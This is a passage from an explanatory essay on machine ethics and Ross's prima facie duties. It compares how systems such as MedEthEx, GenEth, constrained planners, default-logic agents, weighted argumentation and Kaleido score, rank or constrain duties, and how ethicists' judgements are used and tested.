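Mary's case is worse. Going to the airport keeps one promise (+1) and breaks another (−1), and going to the gym does the reverse. If the program combines these into one fidelity score, both actions score 0, just as they would if Mary had made no promises. With a separate score for each friend, the two actions would be (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which at least shows whom Mary will disappoint.

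Negative scores can also appear when nobody has a complaint. In all four of MedEthEx's training cases, both actions violate at least one duty, partly because the program lowers an action's score when the alternative would have done more good. A violation under every option therefore can't be what identifies a real dilemma, because even the case of the patient with the minor virus would qualify. A rule that only identifies the preferable action also can't show that every action is wrong. If Sophie's two options had equal scores, neither would be preferable under the rule, which is close to implying that she may save either child.

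### Keeping track of what you owe

To get from the broken appointment to the apology, a program would need at least three additions:

- **A named person for each duty.** The score would be −1 for fidelity *to Clara*, with a note of what you promised her.
- **A memory of violations.** The program would keep this entry after you had acted.
- **A rule that creates new duties.** For example, if you have broken a promise to someone, you have a duty to explain and make it up to that person.

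The next day, ringing Clara would score +1 for reparation to her, and spending the evening reading would score −1. The new duty would then be weighed against your others as usual.

The rule would need to specify when the duty ends, perhaps when Clara accepts your apology or tells you not to worry about it. It would also need to specify which violations create this duty. Breaking a promise to a friend does, but giving to one good charity instead of another usually doesn't. And if a second emergency stops you from ringing Clara, you should probably make one longer apology, not two.

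None of this is technically difficult. A library's lending software records who borrowed a book, marks it overdue and charges a fine. Philosophers call an instruction about what to do after a violation a contrary-to-duty imperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people do wrong so often that a moral theory without clear instructions of this kind would have limited practical use.

The eldercare robot that Liao and colleagues describe keeps track of its reminders and warnings only to follow its progress through a procedure. It doesn't record whom it has let down. Adding a perception for "promised" would let the robot register that it had promised to announce a patient's favourite show, but not that it had missed the start. Its duty to honour commitments also doesn't specify to whom each commitment is owed. That hardly matters with one patient, but it would in a care home where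 the robot had made promises to two residents.

In the model of Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, promises to different people can count as different reasons. A user could also enter "you let Clara down yesterday" as a reason to ring her, but the user would then have to notice that yesterday's choice had created today's reason, which is what the third addition is meant to do.

### Fifteen dollars for fifteen minutes

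John, the late wedding guest with the $15 in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, has everything on the list above. He knows whom he let down, remembers by how much, and has a rule for making amends, a dollar a minute. He tells George that "we'll be even". A weighted sum would give the same result if it scored his lateness −1 for fidelity and the payment +1 for reparation, since the total would be 0, the same as if he had arrived on time.

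Money may settle part of what John owes George. If John was bringing the rings and the photographer charged George $200 for the extra time, John should pay the $200. But he also treated the wedding as if it didn't matter much, and offering money for that only repeats the insult. George needs John to acknowledge that he let him down. A program could record the two debts separately, the first as an amount of money and the second as an entry that only George can close. It should also keep the original −1, because if amends could cancel a violation, anyone rich enough could break whatever promises they liked.

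People do sometimes reason this way. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents treated the fine as a price. Before the fine, a late parent presumably felt they owed the teacher an apology.

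### Making amends without guilt

A designer can reply that these systems are built to choose actions, which doesn't require feelings. Ross gives this some support, since he held that our duty is to do certain acts, not to have certain motives. Making it up to Clara is an act, so a program could do it, or remind you to. Ross thought that people in this position do feel compunction, but he didn't list feeling it as a duty.

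Some philosophers doubt that even people need such feelings. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* reports Gilbert Harman's view that basically moral people may consistently act well without ever feeling guilt. *How Should One Feel?* (2002) disputes the common assumption that guilt, remorse and regret are appropriate after acting in a dilemma. If guilt is valuable mainly because it leads people to make amends, a rule requiring amends could serve the same purpose.

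Cholbi objects to explaining self-reproach by its usefulness, because a feeling can have good effects without being warranted by what happened. His own explanation is that we assume when we deliberate that every dilemma has a solution, and that a very hard one makes us fear we have fallen short of this ideal. That may help to explain Sophie's guilt, but not your compunction about Clara, since stopping at the accident was an easy decision. Cholbi's objection to usefulness has little force against a program that makes amends without feeling anything, because it has no guilt to justify.

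Negative scores help explain a choice to the person it affects. When the eldercare robot warns a patient who has refused his medication, Liao and colleagues explain that reducing harm overrides the violated duties to do good and to respect his autonomy. The robot could easily turn this into an apology for pressing him that includes the reason. The apology would have to use all the scores of the chosen action, including those for duties that both actions violate equally. It makes sense to leave those duties out of a comparison, but someone you let down may deserve an apology even if the alternative would have let them down just as badly.

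## Limits and priorities in place of trade-offs

With weighted sums and learned rules, a machine chooses between two actions by weighing a gain on one duty against a loss on another. Other researchers also use several duties that can be overridden, but avoid these trade-offs. They limit how far a whole plan may neglect duties, rank the reasons for acting, or treat some duties as constraints that no benefit can override.

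### A budget for neglected duties

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) applies prima facie duties to machines that plan several steps ahead. Its planner uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. The model lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such move. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

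Svegliato and colleagues don't want to build ethics into the reward. Small changes to a reward can have unpredictable effects on behaviour, and a single reward forces a conversion between the task and the duties. They therefore use the reward only for the task and add ethics as a separate condition. For prima facie duties, this condition needs a list of duties, a penalty for neglecting each duty in each state, and a tolerance *τ*. The expected total penalty from a state *s* is

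*J*(*s*) = the sum, over each possible next state *s*′, of (probability of *s*′) × (penalties for duties neglected in *s*′ + *J*(*s*′)).

A policy is allowed if its expected total penalty from the start is at most *τ*. The planner picks the allowed policy that does best at the task.

Suppose your task is to arrive on time to meet a friend, and there is a one in ten chance that you will come across an accident on the way. Breaking the appointment has a penalty of 3, leaving the victims without help has a penalty of 20, and the tolerance is 1.

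| Policy | Expected penalty | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if there is an accident | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | Yes |
| Drive on | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | No |

This seems right, but the planner can also choose policies that leave some decisions to chance. Driving past the victims 41% of the time has an expected penalty of just under 1. It also gets you to more appointments on time than always stopping, so the planner would prefer it. If the chance of an accident were only one in 25, driving on every time would have an expected penalty of 0.8, and you would never have to stop.

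The limit applies to an average taken before you set out, so an unlikely situation counts for little, however badly you would act in it. Ross, though, asked what you ought to do in the situation you are actually in. Applying the limit again at the scene of the accident doesn't help, because stopping then has a penalty of 3 and driving on has a penalty of 20, both above the limit of 1. Svegliato and colleagues call a system with no allowed policy "unrealizable" and advise its developer to reconsider the model or the ethical settings. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) criticise the planner for this. Their own method always returns a policy, the one least likely to lead to an outcome that gives grounds for regret.

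### How a car spends its tolerance

*An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020) describes an early demonstration in which a simulated robot crossing a library had duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people. It took a longer path and did 15.2% worse on its task as a result. The 2021 paper uses a simulated self-driving car with two duties. The car neglects "smooth operation" if it drives 10 miles per hour below the speed limit when there are few pedestrians. It neglects "careful operation" if it drives 10 miles per hour above the limit, or at the limit when there are many pedestrians. Neglecting "careful operation" carries the higher penalty.

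The table shows roughly how much longer each of three journeys takes than it would in a car that ignores ethics. In the top row, the planner forbids careless driving outright.

| Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No careless driving | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Tolerance of 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |

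These two duties never conflict. When there are few pedestrians, driving at the limit satisfies both, and when there are many, driving below it does. Since there is no conflict for the tolerance to settle, the car uses it to arrive sooner. With a tolerance of 9, it sometimes broke the speed limit on the first road when there were few pedestrians, and drove at the limit there when there were many. For Ross, only a weightier duty can override a duty, and being in a hurry doesn't normally create one.

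A small user study had a similar result. Seven planning and robotics experts had to limit a car to driving carelessly at most once per journey on average, and prevent it from ever speeding among many pedestrians. When they did this by setting penalties and a tolerance, every policy contained exactly one violation. This method was still easier than changing the reward. It took an average of 24 minutes instead of 45, and most of the policies made by changing the reward were too careless or slower than necessary. Setting penalties and a tolerance is a good way to make a machine meet a stated limit, but the machine will use the whole allowance if that helps with its task.

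Svegliato and colleagues let developers choose the tolerance, and the numbers 3, 6 and 9 have no independent justification. One principled choice would be the smallest expected penalty that any policy can achieve. In the accident example this is 0.3, and the only allowed policy is to stop. But the planner would then be minimising a weighted sum of duties again, with the task as a tie-breaker. The weights need not be fixed, because the penalty for neglecting a duty can differ from state to state, as Ross thought its stringency does, but someone still has to supply the penalty for each state.

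A higher tolerance also brings back the conversion between duties and the task. By a standard result in linear programming, the planner's policy also maximises the reward minus the penalties multiplied by some fixed rate. On the first journey, raising the tolerance from 3 to 6 saves 4.1 percentage points, and raising it from 6 to 9 saves almost the same again. Nobody chose the resulting exchange rate, under which each extra unit of penalty saves about 1.4 points.

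The choice of duties matters as much as the tolerance, because whoever lists the duties also decides, perhaps without noticing, whose interests count. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein point out in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* that a duty to stay in lane protects a car's passengers and other motorists but may leave out cyclists and pedestrians.

### Reasons that defeat other reasons

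The philosopher John Horty uses priorities instead of penalties. His *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) adapts default logic, which computer scientists developed to draw conclusions from rules with exceptions. A default is a rule such as "if you promised to meet someone, meet them". Its premise, that you promised, is a reason for its conclusion. Some defaults have priority over others.

A scenario is any set of defaults, and you can think of it as the reasons you have decided to act on. Within a scenario, a default is

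- triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions
- conflicted if the facts and the scenario's conclusions rule out its own conclusion
- defeated if a triggered default with higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own

A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it, and what you ought to do follows from the proper scenarios.

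In the broken promise case, the facts are that you promised to meet your friend, there has been an accident, and you can't both keep the appointment and help. One default goes from the promise to keeping the appointment, and another, which has priority, goes from the accident to helping.

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither default | Both | Neither | Promise | Accident | No |
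| Promise | Both | Accident | Promise | Neither | No |
| Accident | Both | Promise | Promise | Accident | Yes |
| Both defaults | Both | Both | Promise | Neither | No |

Only the scenario with the accident default is proper, so you ought to help. The promise default is defeated but still triggered, which fits Ross's view that the promise still counts.

Horty's logic can also represent what Dancy calls disablers. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2014) gives the example of someone who says that Tweety is a bird but turns out to be unable to distinguish birds from other objects. The logic can treat the charity collector's fraud the same way, as removing the reason to pay her.

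Priorities don't have to rank every pair of reasons. Nair and Horty describe someone who has accidentally promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed. Neither promise has priority, so there are two proper scenarios. On one reading of the logic, the person ought to dine with each twin, though they can't dine with both. On another, their only obligation is to dine with one or the other. The logic can therefore represent both sides of the dispute over whether there are real dilemmas, which a pair of tied scores can't.

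A fixed ordering also fits Ross poorly in another way. If accidents have priority over promises, a scraped bumper overrides even a solemn promise. A designer could write separate defaults for minor accidents, serious accidents, casual promises and solemn ones, but the list would soon grow long. Horty also lets defaults set the priorities. For example, a default could rank a promise higher if it was solemn. Ross denied that anyone could state general rules for comparing stringency, but a default only has to hold normally. His own remark that keeping a promise should normally come before benevolence has this form.

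### Agents that learn from a judge's corrections

In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues designed a reinforcement-learning agent that uses Horty's logic. In their test world, the agent must carry a parcel across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

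The example has two defaults: if someone is on the bridge, wait, and if someone is drowning, rescue them, with rescuing taking priority. The agent learns to deliver parcels by trial and error, but a filter blocks any move that doesn't fit the obligations it has derived. If there are several proper scenarios, it picks one at random.

The agent can learn these defaults and priorities from a "moral judge". If it ignores someone who is drowning, the judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning, and the agent adds the missing default. It can learn which default has priority from similar feedback. These corrections contain more information than the verdicts given to GenEth because they include the reason, so the agent doesn't have to guess which of several differences between two actions mattered.

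Baum and colleagues left testing to later work. Dargasz built a prototype for *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), with a rule-based program in place of the human judge. In the first experiments, the agent learned its reasons from the program's feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz also compared the prototype with a common alternative that uses separate rewards for moral behaviour and for the task, and concluded that the reason-based approach was promising.

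The experiments show that the learning method can work, but not that it would cope with a real judge, who may give inconsistent corrections. If the judge put rescuing first on Monday and waiting first on Tuesday, no single ordering could satisfy both corrections. The agent would need a finer distinction, perhaps between a person who can swim and one who can't. Dargasz also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities. If the duty to rescue depends only on whether someone is in the water, a nearly hopeless rescue counts as much as an easy one.

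The example ordering also departs from Ross, who thought the duty not to injure was more stringent than the duty to help. Dargasz writes that an agent that puts rescue first, and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning, is arguably reasoning soundly. Yet pushing someone into dangerous water is an injury. The agent may be able to pull both people out, which would make the push easier to defend, but it would put rescue first either way. A judge could teach the agent the opposite priority, but that would forbid even a harmless push that saved a life.

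### Weights on facts instead of principles

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) adds numbers to the kind of argumentation that Liao and colleagues applied to the eldercare robot. Its example is the familiar one of a care robot that brings medicine to a patient who refuses it.

The principles "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently" are assumptions. Baldi and colleagues give neither a weight, because they don't want to rank principles in advance. They weight the facts instead, assigning 7 to the risk of physical harm and 9 to the patient's refusal. The risk and beneficence support giving the medicine, and the refusal and autonomy support withholding it. Giving the medicine to a patient who refuses it counts against the autonomy assumption, and withholding it from a patient at risk counts against the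 beneficence assumption.

An argument has the same weight as the weakest fact it uses. Each attack relies on both the risk and the refusal, so each has a weight of 7. If the user tolerates no conflict, there are two acceptable positions, one for each principle. If the user accepts a conflict of 7, there is a third, which keeps both principles and supports both actions. A robot can't both give and withhold the medicine, so this position mainly measures how serious the conflict is. Withholding the medicine has a weight of 9 and giving it has a weight of 7, so Baldi and colleagues say that the system slightly recommends respecting the refusal. A person can override this recommendation.

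Leaving the decision to a person and taking the weights from the situation are both close to what Ross advised. But the machine's recommendation depends on comparing a point of risk directly with a point of refusal, which amounts to giving the two principles equal weight. This comparison raises the same question about a common unit as a weighted sum does.

The recommendation is also sensitive to the risk value. This value is supposed to come from a fuzzy system, which turns ratings into labels such as "high", applies rules to the labels and converts the result back into a number. Baldi and colleagues say that a patient with a severity of 90% and reduced mental capacity rated at 80% has a risk of 95%. Their worked example uses the same two ratings but assumes a risk of 7 out of 10. If the risk were 9.5, the system would recommend giving the medicine.

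Reduced mental capacity ought to affect the weight given to autonomy as well as the risk. In MedEthEx, a refusal counts for less if it isn't fully autonomous. Here the patient's mental state contributes to the risk, but the score of 9 for refusing depends only on how reluctant he is, so a confused patient who refuses firmly gets the same weight for autonomy as a clear-headed one.

### Five rescuers

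Designers can also have a machine check constraints first and compare benefits only among the options that remain. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tests combinations of this kind in a simulated search and rescue. Each of the 1,000 random scenarios had a 20-by-20 grid, five victims, five 4-by-4 hazard zones and one rescue vehicle with room for two people. The user told the agent which victim to rescue. Any victim still waiting after 45 units of time was lost.

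On the way, the agent could consider picking up another victim within five cells. It estimated the benefit with a weighted sum:

100 × people rescued + 50 × people on board − 100 × people dead − hazard exposure − time.

The five agents differed in whether they would make such a detour, whether they treated hazard zones as off limits, and whether they first checked that they could still save the assigned victim. The last column shows how often each one saved that victim when crossing a hazard took no extra time.

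| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Protects the assignment | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

When entering a hazard cell took six units of time instead of one, the amoral agent's rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81%.

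The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 people without the time penalty, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Keeping its commitment didn't reduce the number of people rescued overall, and the formula may explain why. Picking up a victim four cells away adds 50 points and subtracts 4 for time, so the detour looks worthwhile. But the calculation ends at the pickup, so it leaves out the 100 points the agent will lose if the detour leads to the assigned victim's death. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would often refuse the same detour. The results are therefore stronger evidence against short-sighted calculation than against utilitarianism.

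Under the hazard constraint, most of the people the deontic and dutiful agents failed to rescue were probably in the fire, smoke or flood, though the averages don't show this. The hazard zones cover up to 80 of the 400 cells, so nearly a fifth of assigned victims should be inside one if their positions are random. The two agents failed to rescue almost exactly that share, whether or not hazards slowed them down. Ross would count danger to a vehicle as a reason to stay out, but saving a life could outweigh it.

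The rule protecting the assigned task is just as rigid. When the task is a rescue, refusing to abandon one person for another is reasonable. But if the task were to deliver a parcel on time, the same rule would let the agent stop for a drowning person only if the parcel could still arrive on time. In Ross's example, the agent would drive past the accident to keep its appointment. This is close to Kant's view of promises, which Ross rejected.

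### Two aunts and a wedding

For Ross, the right act has the greatest balance of rightness over wrongness, so several reasons on the same side should be able to add up. In Nair and Horty's example, a man is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He wouldn't go just to see his aunt Olive, or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both.

Default logic gives the wrong answer if it contains only the three obvious reasons. The inconvenience has priority over seeing Olive and over seeing Petunia, so it defeats each separately, and he stays at home. Someone could add a fourth default, that seeing both aunts is a reason to go, and give it the highest priority. But Nair and Horty find it implausible that this reason has nothing to do with the other two. If its strength comes from theirs, the logic needs a rule for combining priorities. An ordering doesn't contain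 enough information to provide one, because the inconvenience can outrank seeing each aunt whether or not it outranks seeing both.

Weighted argumentation uses numbers, but the version that Baldi and colleagues programmed doesn't add them together. Suppose each aunt has a weight of 2 and the inconvenience has a weight of 3. An argument that mentions both aunts still has a weight of 2, because an argument is as strong as its weakest fact, so adding a fact can lower the weight but never raise it. For two aunts to count for more than one, the man would have to enter "both aunts will be there" as a separate fact with its own weight. Baldi and colleagues are working on other ways of combining weights. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) shows that argumentation can take the number of arguments into account, by ranking an argument higher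 if two others defend it against each attack instead of one. With this method the man would go to the wedding, but two trivial reasons could also defeat one serious one.

The rescue agents add up benefits, but only for the options their constraints allow. Saving two extra victims counts for more than saving one, but the dutiful agent would not give up its assigned victim, however many others it could save instead.

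Penalties add up automatically. If missing each aunt has a penalty of 2 and the inconvenience has a penalty of 3, staying at home totals 4 and going totals 3. With a tolerance of 3, the man has to go. But not all reasons accumulate. In another of Nair and Horty's examples, each of two symptoms alone suggests a different disease treated with the same drug, but both together suggest a third disease for which that drug is unsuitable. A planner with a penalty for leaving each symptom untreated would assign the highest penalty to withholding the drug from a patient with both symptoms, who shouldn't have it, unless someone had entered different penalties for the two symptoms together.

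## Whose judgement supplies the scores and verdicts

Someone has to set a planner's penalties, and a judge has to correct Baum and colleagues' agent. In the Andersons' systems, ethicists both score the actions in each training case and decide which action is preferable. If the ethicists judge badly, even a perfect comparison rule will only repeat their mistakes more consistently.

The Andersons think ethicists judge moral questions well. Hooker and Kim quote a 2011 passage in which the Andersons say that people who have studied ethics for years have an expertise most others lack. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson compared ethics with other academic disciplines and said that people have trouble seeing why anyone needs an expert in it because they make moral decisions every day. But he said their usual approach is partial and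 inconsistent and overlooks many relevant factors. Susan Anderson wanted ethicists who also know the field in which the machine will work.

In their 2014 paper, Anderson and Anderson argued that ethicists already agree about many particular cases. They expected this agreement to extend to most of the work machines will do, because people agree more easily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. This is plausible because a care robot has no children to favour or career to protect, so some of the hardest questions about what people owe each other don't arise for it.

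The Andersons also held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. GenEth can still help in such cases by showing whether the ethicists see different features in a case, score the same features differently or weigh them differently.

Susan Anderson has since relaxed this restriction. She said in the 2021 interview that, until recently, she and Michael Anderson opposed letting machines act on their own where lives are at stake, because even ethicists disagree about such decisions. Discussions with the researcher Edmond Awad led her to accept a role for public opinion, for instance on driverless cars. She thinks these cars would cause fewer deaths than distracted or tired drivers, and that people are more likely to accept the cars if they have a say in the rules. A society could therefore adopt the majority's view of what a car should do when someone may die,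 and ethicists could challenge that view later.

She favors consulting the public because it would help people accept the cars, a reason that doesn't depend on the public judging well. She considers the new position consistent with the old one because people would still write the rules. But people write the rules for every machine of this kind, so if that were enough, the restriction would never have excluded anything.

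### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson checked GenEth's rules against ethicists' answers in what they call an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's 1950 test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person. They give the same dilemmas to ethicists and the machine, and the machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists'.

Five ethicists each answered all 28 multiple-choice questions, which covered four domains: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

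| Ethicist | Answers matching the system | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project's own ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Second | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Third | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Fourth | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Fifth | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| Without the project's ethicist | 95 of 112 | 85% |

If every question had two options, guessing would match the system about half the time, so 85% is a good result. But 17 of the questions, about 60%, were training cases, which GenEth's rules fit by construction. An outside ethicist's agreement on those cases supports the original verdicts, but only agreement on the other 11 questions is evidence that the program generalises well.

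In one of the two new questions about driving, the driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit. The ethicists could answer in words, but the rule takes scores as input, and it makes the car take over only if someone scores mild speeding as a violation. The test therefore measures that person's scoring as well as the rule.

The Andersons stress that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system on each of the 28 questions, and that all five agreed on 17. They see this as a consensus. The 17 dissenting answers fell on the other 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. The project's own ethicist never dissented. On the six questions with two dissenters, therefore, the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the majority depended on the project's ethicist.

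The most contested domain was the refusal of treatment, the dilemma the team built MedEthEx for. The Andersons reply that autonomous machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains. Their reply is reasonable, but the team had chosen medicine partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed with one another. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson still described this dilemma as one "where the ethics is clear".

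The 2014 paper suggests giving each clause of a rule a degree of certainty, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its training case. A machine could then act alone on a clause that all five ethicists supported, and ask a person for help when they had split three to two.

The Andersons also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to emphasize the relevant features more. Rewording could clear up misunderstandings, but it could also steer the ethicists towards the system's answer, since the questions would emphasize the features the system uses.

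The test gives some evidence that GenEth can reproduce most ethicists' verdicts in narrow domains. It cannot show that ethicists have special expertise, because nobody else took it, and five nurses or bus drivers might have given the same answers. The ethicists' agreement also does not show that their shared verdicts are correct.

### Experts' intuitions and other people's

Hooker and Kim think machine ethics should not rely on moral intuition at all. They accept that intuition may be an important part of ethical reasoning, but say it isn't an argument. They point to experiments in which morally irrelevant details influenced people's intuitions, and say professionals' intuitions are not significantly different from anyone else's.

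Hooker and Kim acknowledge in a footnote that their evidence for this last claim is indirect. The review they cite examines whether ethicists live up to their own moral beliefs. Hooker and Kim reason that people often act on their intuitions, so ethicists' behaviour is a guide to how reliable their intuitions are. But GenEth needs only ethicists' judgements, and someone can judge correctly that she should visit her mother more often and still not go.

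More direct evidence supports Hooker and Kim. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which they presented moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. The Andersons could reply that those puzzles were hard by design, whereas GenEth learns from cases on which ethicists agree. But if the cases are so easy that their order doesn't matter, ordinary people could probably judge them equally well.

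Hooker and Kim also find it inconsistent to give driverless cars human intuitions when one of the main reasons for building the cars is that human error causes accidents. This argument is weaker, because tired and distracted drivers crash when they notice things too late, and that is no reason to distrust an ethicist who has a week to think about a case.

Their last complaint is that the Andersons' system cannot handle cases where ethicists disagree. Keeping the machine out of the decision doesn't solve this, they say, because not choosing is itself a choice. That is true of a car already on the road, but a medication robot can call an overseer, and a designer can decide not to put a machine in a contested domain.

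### Rules from a generalisation test

Hooker and Kim would derive a machine's rules from the reasons for an action. They represent an action plan as a conditional of the form "if certain reasons apply, do a certain thing". For example, a shopper who sees an unguarded watch might have the plan "if I would like a new watch and can get away with stealing this one, I will steal it".

The generalisation test is whether you can rationally believe that your reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted as you do. For an agent *a* with reasons *C* and action *A*, it must be rational to believe that the following is possible:

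*C*(*a*) and *A*(*a*), and for every person *x*, if *C*(*x*) then *A*(*x*).

The theft fails because if everyone who wanted a watch and could get away with stealing one did so, the shop would lock up its watches, and you could no longer get away with it.

People could try to pass the test by describing their reasons very narrowly. Suppose an ambulance driver with no emergency uses his siren because heavy traffic is making him late for a meeting with his boss. That situation is rare, so his plan would still work if every driver in exactly that situation did the same. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is true of his reasoning. If he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he needs to be punctual, and the plan fails the test.

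They add a principle of autonomy, which forbids plans that interfere with other people's plans. If you plan to cross the road when no cars are coming, someone who pulls you out of a car's path does not interfere with your plan. A plan also does not violate the principle if the people affected have given informed consent.

This approach needs no duty scores or panel of ethicists, but it still relies on intuition. Someone has to decide what the ambulance driver's real reasons are and what counts as interference, a concept that Hooker and Kim leave unanalysed. Their argument against the Andersons also relies on intuition, since their example of the manager sent to prison works only because readers already think the company should not frame her.

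The generalisation test also fails to settle the conflict Ross began with. If everyone broke trivial appointments to help at accidents, people could still make appointments and help. If everyone drove past accidents to keep trivial appointments, people could still arrive on time. Both plans pass, although Ross thought only one was right. A program could use the test to exclude some actions before comparing the others, but the test cannot replace the comparison.

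### One duty instead of several

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* the philosophers Lucas and Comstock object to the theory behind the scores. They argue that people have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as people. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. They count an option as good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy.

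The Andersons favour prima facie duties partly because such duties allow for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock suspect that this begs the question against utilitarianism. Suppose a utilitarian calculation favours giving the religious patient his antibiotic against his will. For the Andersons, his right to refuse is an exception that a good theory must allow. A utilitarian denies that the exception is justified, so it can't be neutral evidence against utilitarianism.

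Lucas and Comstock imagine a future program, HedonMed, that would override even a fully autonomous refusal on the rare occasions when welfare required it. When it lacked time or information, it would fall back on rules of thumb, which they compare to the instruments that guide a pilot who can't see the runway. For example, a hospice patient's family might disagree about whether morphine will spare him pain or dull his last days. HedonMed could follow a rule such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes" until it had the facts to make its own calculation.

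The Andersons have a good answer to the charge of begging the question. Lucas and Comstock agree that moral theories should start from our considered judgements, and they see no alternative. HedonMed would start from the same expert intuitions as EthEl and convert them into numbers, as they say any such program must. Lucas and Comstock also assume that happiness is the only good, which a follower of Ross would reject at least as firmly as they reject Ross's exceptions.

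Their objection is stronger against the way the Andersons' programs learn. If a verdict is only a starting point, a well-supported theory should be able to correct it, but GenEth's rules can't correct verdicts.

Lucas and Comstock are less fair to EthEl itself. Its learned rule lets one duty override another, but they call prima facie duties absolute and say EthEl stops calculating when it reaches a result that contradicts one.

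The paper's own standard is also inconsistent. An option that makes nobody unhappy would seldom include forcing treatment on someone who objects. Yet the paper ends by giving machines the duty to produce "the greatest good", which could require forced treatment.

Expert opinion would also continue to limit HedonMed after its launch. Lucas and Comstock expect doctors to stop using a program whose advice they find inhumane, so HedonMed would be designed to anticipate this and withhold such advice. Doctors then couldn't tell whether a recommendation reflected the patient's welfare or the program's estimate of what they would tolerate.

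### Kaleido and duties scored by a language model

Ethicists have little time to score actions, but a language model can score thousands in a day. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, an early attempt at this, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the relevant values, rights and duties for 31,000 everyday situations and label each value, right or duty as supporting or opposing the action. They then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on the 218,000 results.

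For any action, Kaleido lists considerations and gives each a relevance and a valence, meaning how far it supports or opposes the action. An extension of the system adds these up:

verdict = the sum, over all the considerations, of relevance × valence.

Suppose you lie to protect a friend's feelings. If, for illustration, honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a valence of −0.8, and your friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of +0.7, the total is −0.72 + 0.56 = −0.16, which counts against the lie. The total is a weighted sum, but the weights can change with the situation, as Ross thought they should.

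Relevance is a poor substitute for weight, however, because it measures how sure the model is that a duty matters rather than how much the duty matters. Kaleido's relevance score is the probability it gives to the label "relevant", which it learned by distinguishing considerations that GPT-4 had listed for a situation from ones listed for other situations. When you break an appointment to help at an accident, your promise and the victim's injuries are both certainly relevant. If each has a relevance of 1, and the valences are −1 and +1, the total is 0 even if the injuries matter far more.

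All three reviewers accepted 91% of the considerations in a sample of the data. But they judged whether each consideration was reasonable, which is easier than judging its weight. The relevance scores correlated at only about 0.3 with the share of people who called a consideration relevant. The summed verdicts matched 78% of human judgements in one collection, where always giving the most common answer would match 52%. In another they matched 48%, barely above the 47% for the most common answer.

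### Learning a duty or a writing style

A model could also learn from examples of people's choices, as GenEth does. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested what language models learn from such examples. They used six of Ross's duties (all but gratitude), five more general social values, and superficial preferences such as formal or informal language.

1. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The user always prefers, say, an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally.
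2. The researchers then swap the styles. One assistant avoids harm but writes informally, and the other promotes justice but writes formally.
3. The model predicts which one the user will choose. The benchmark's score is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the style.

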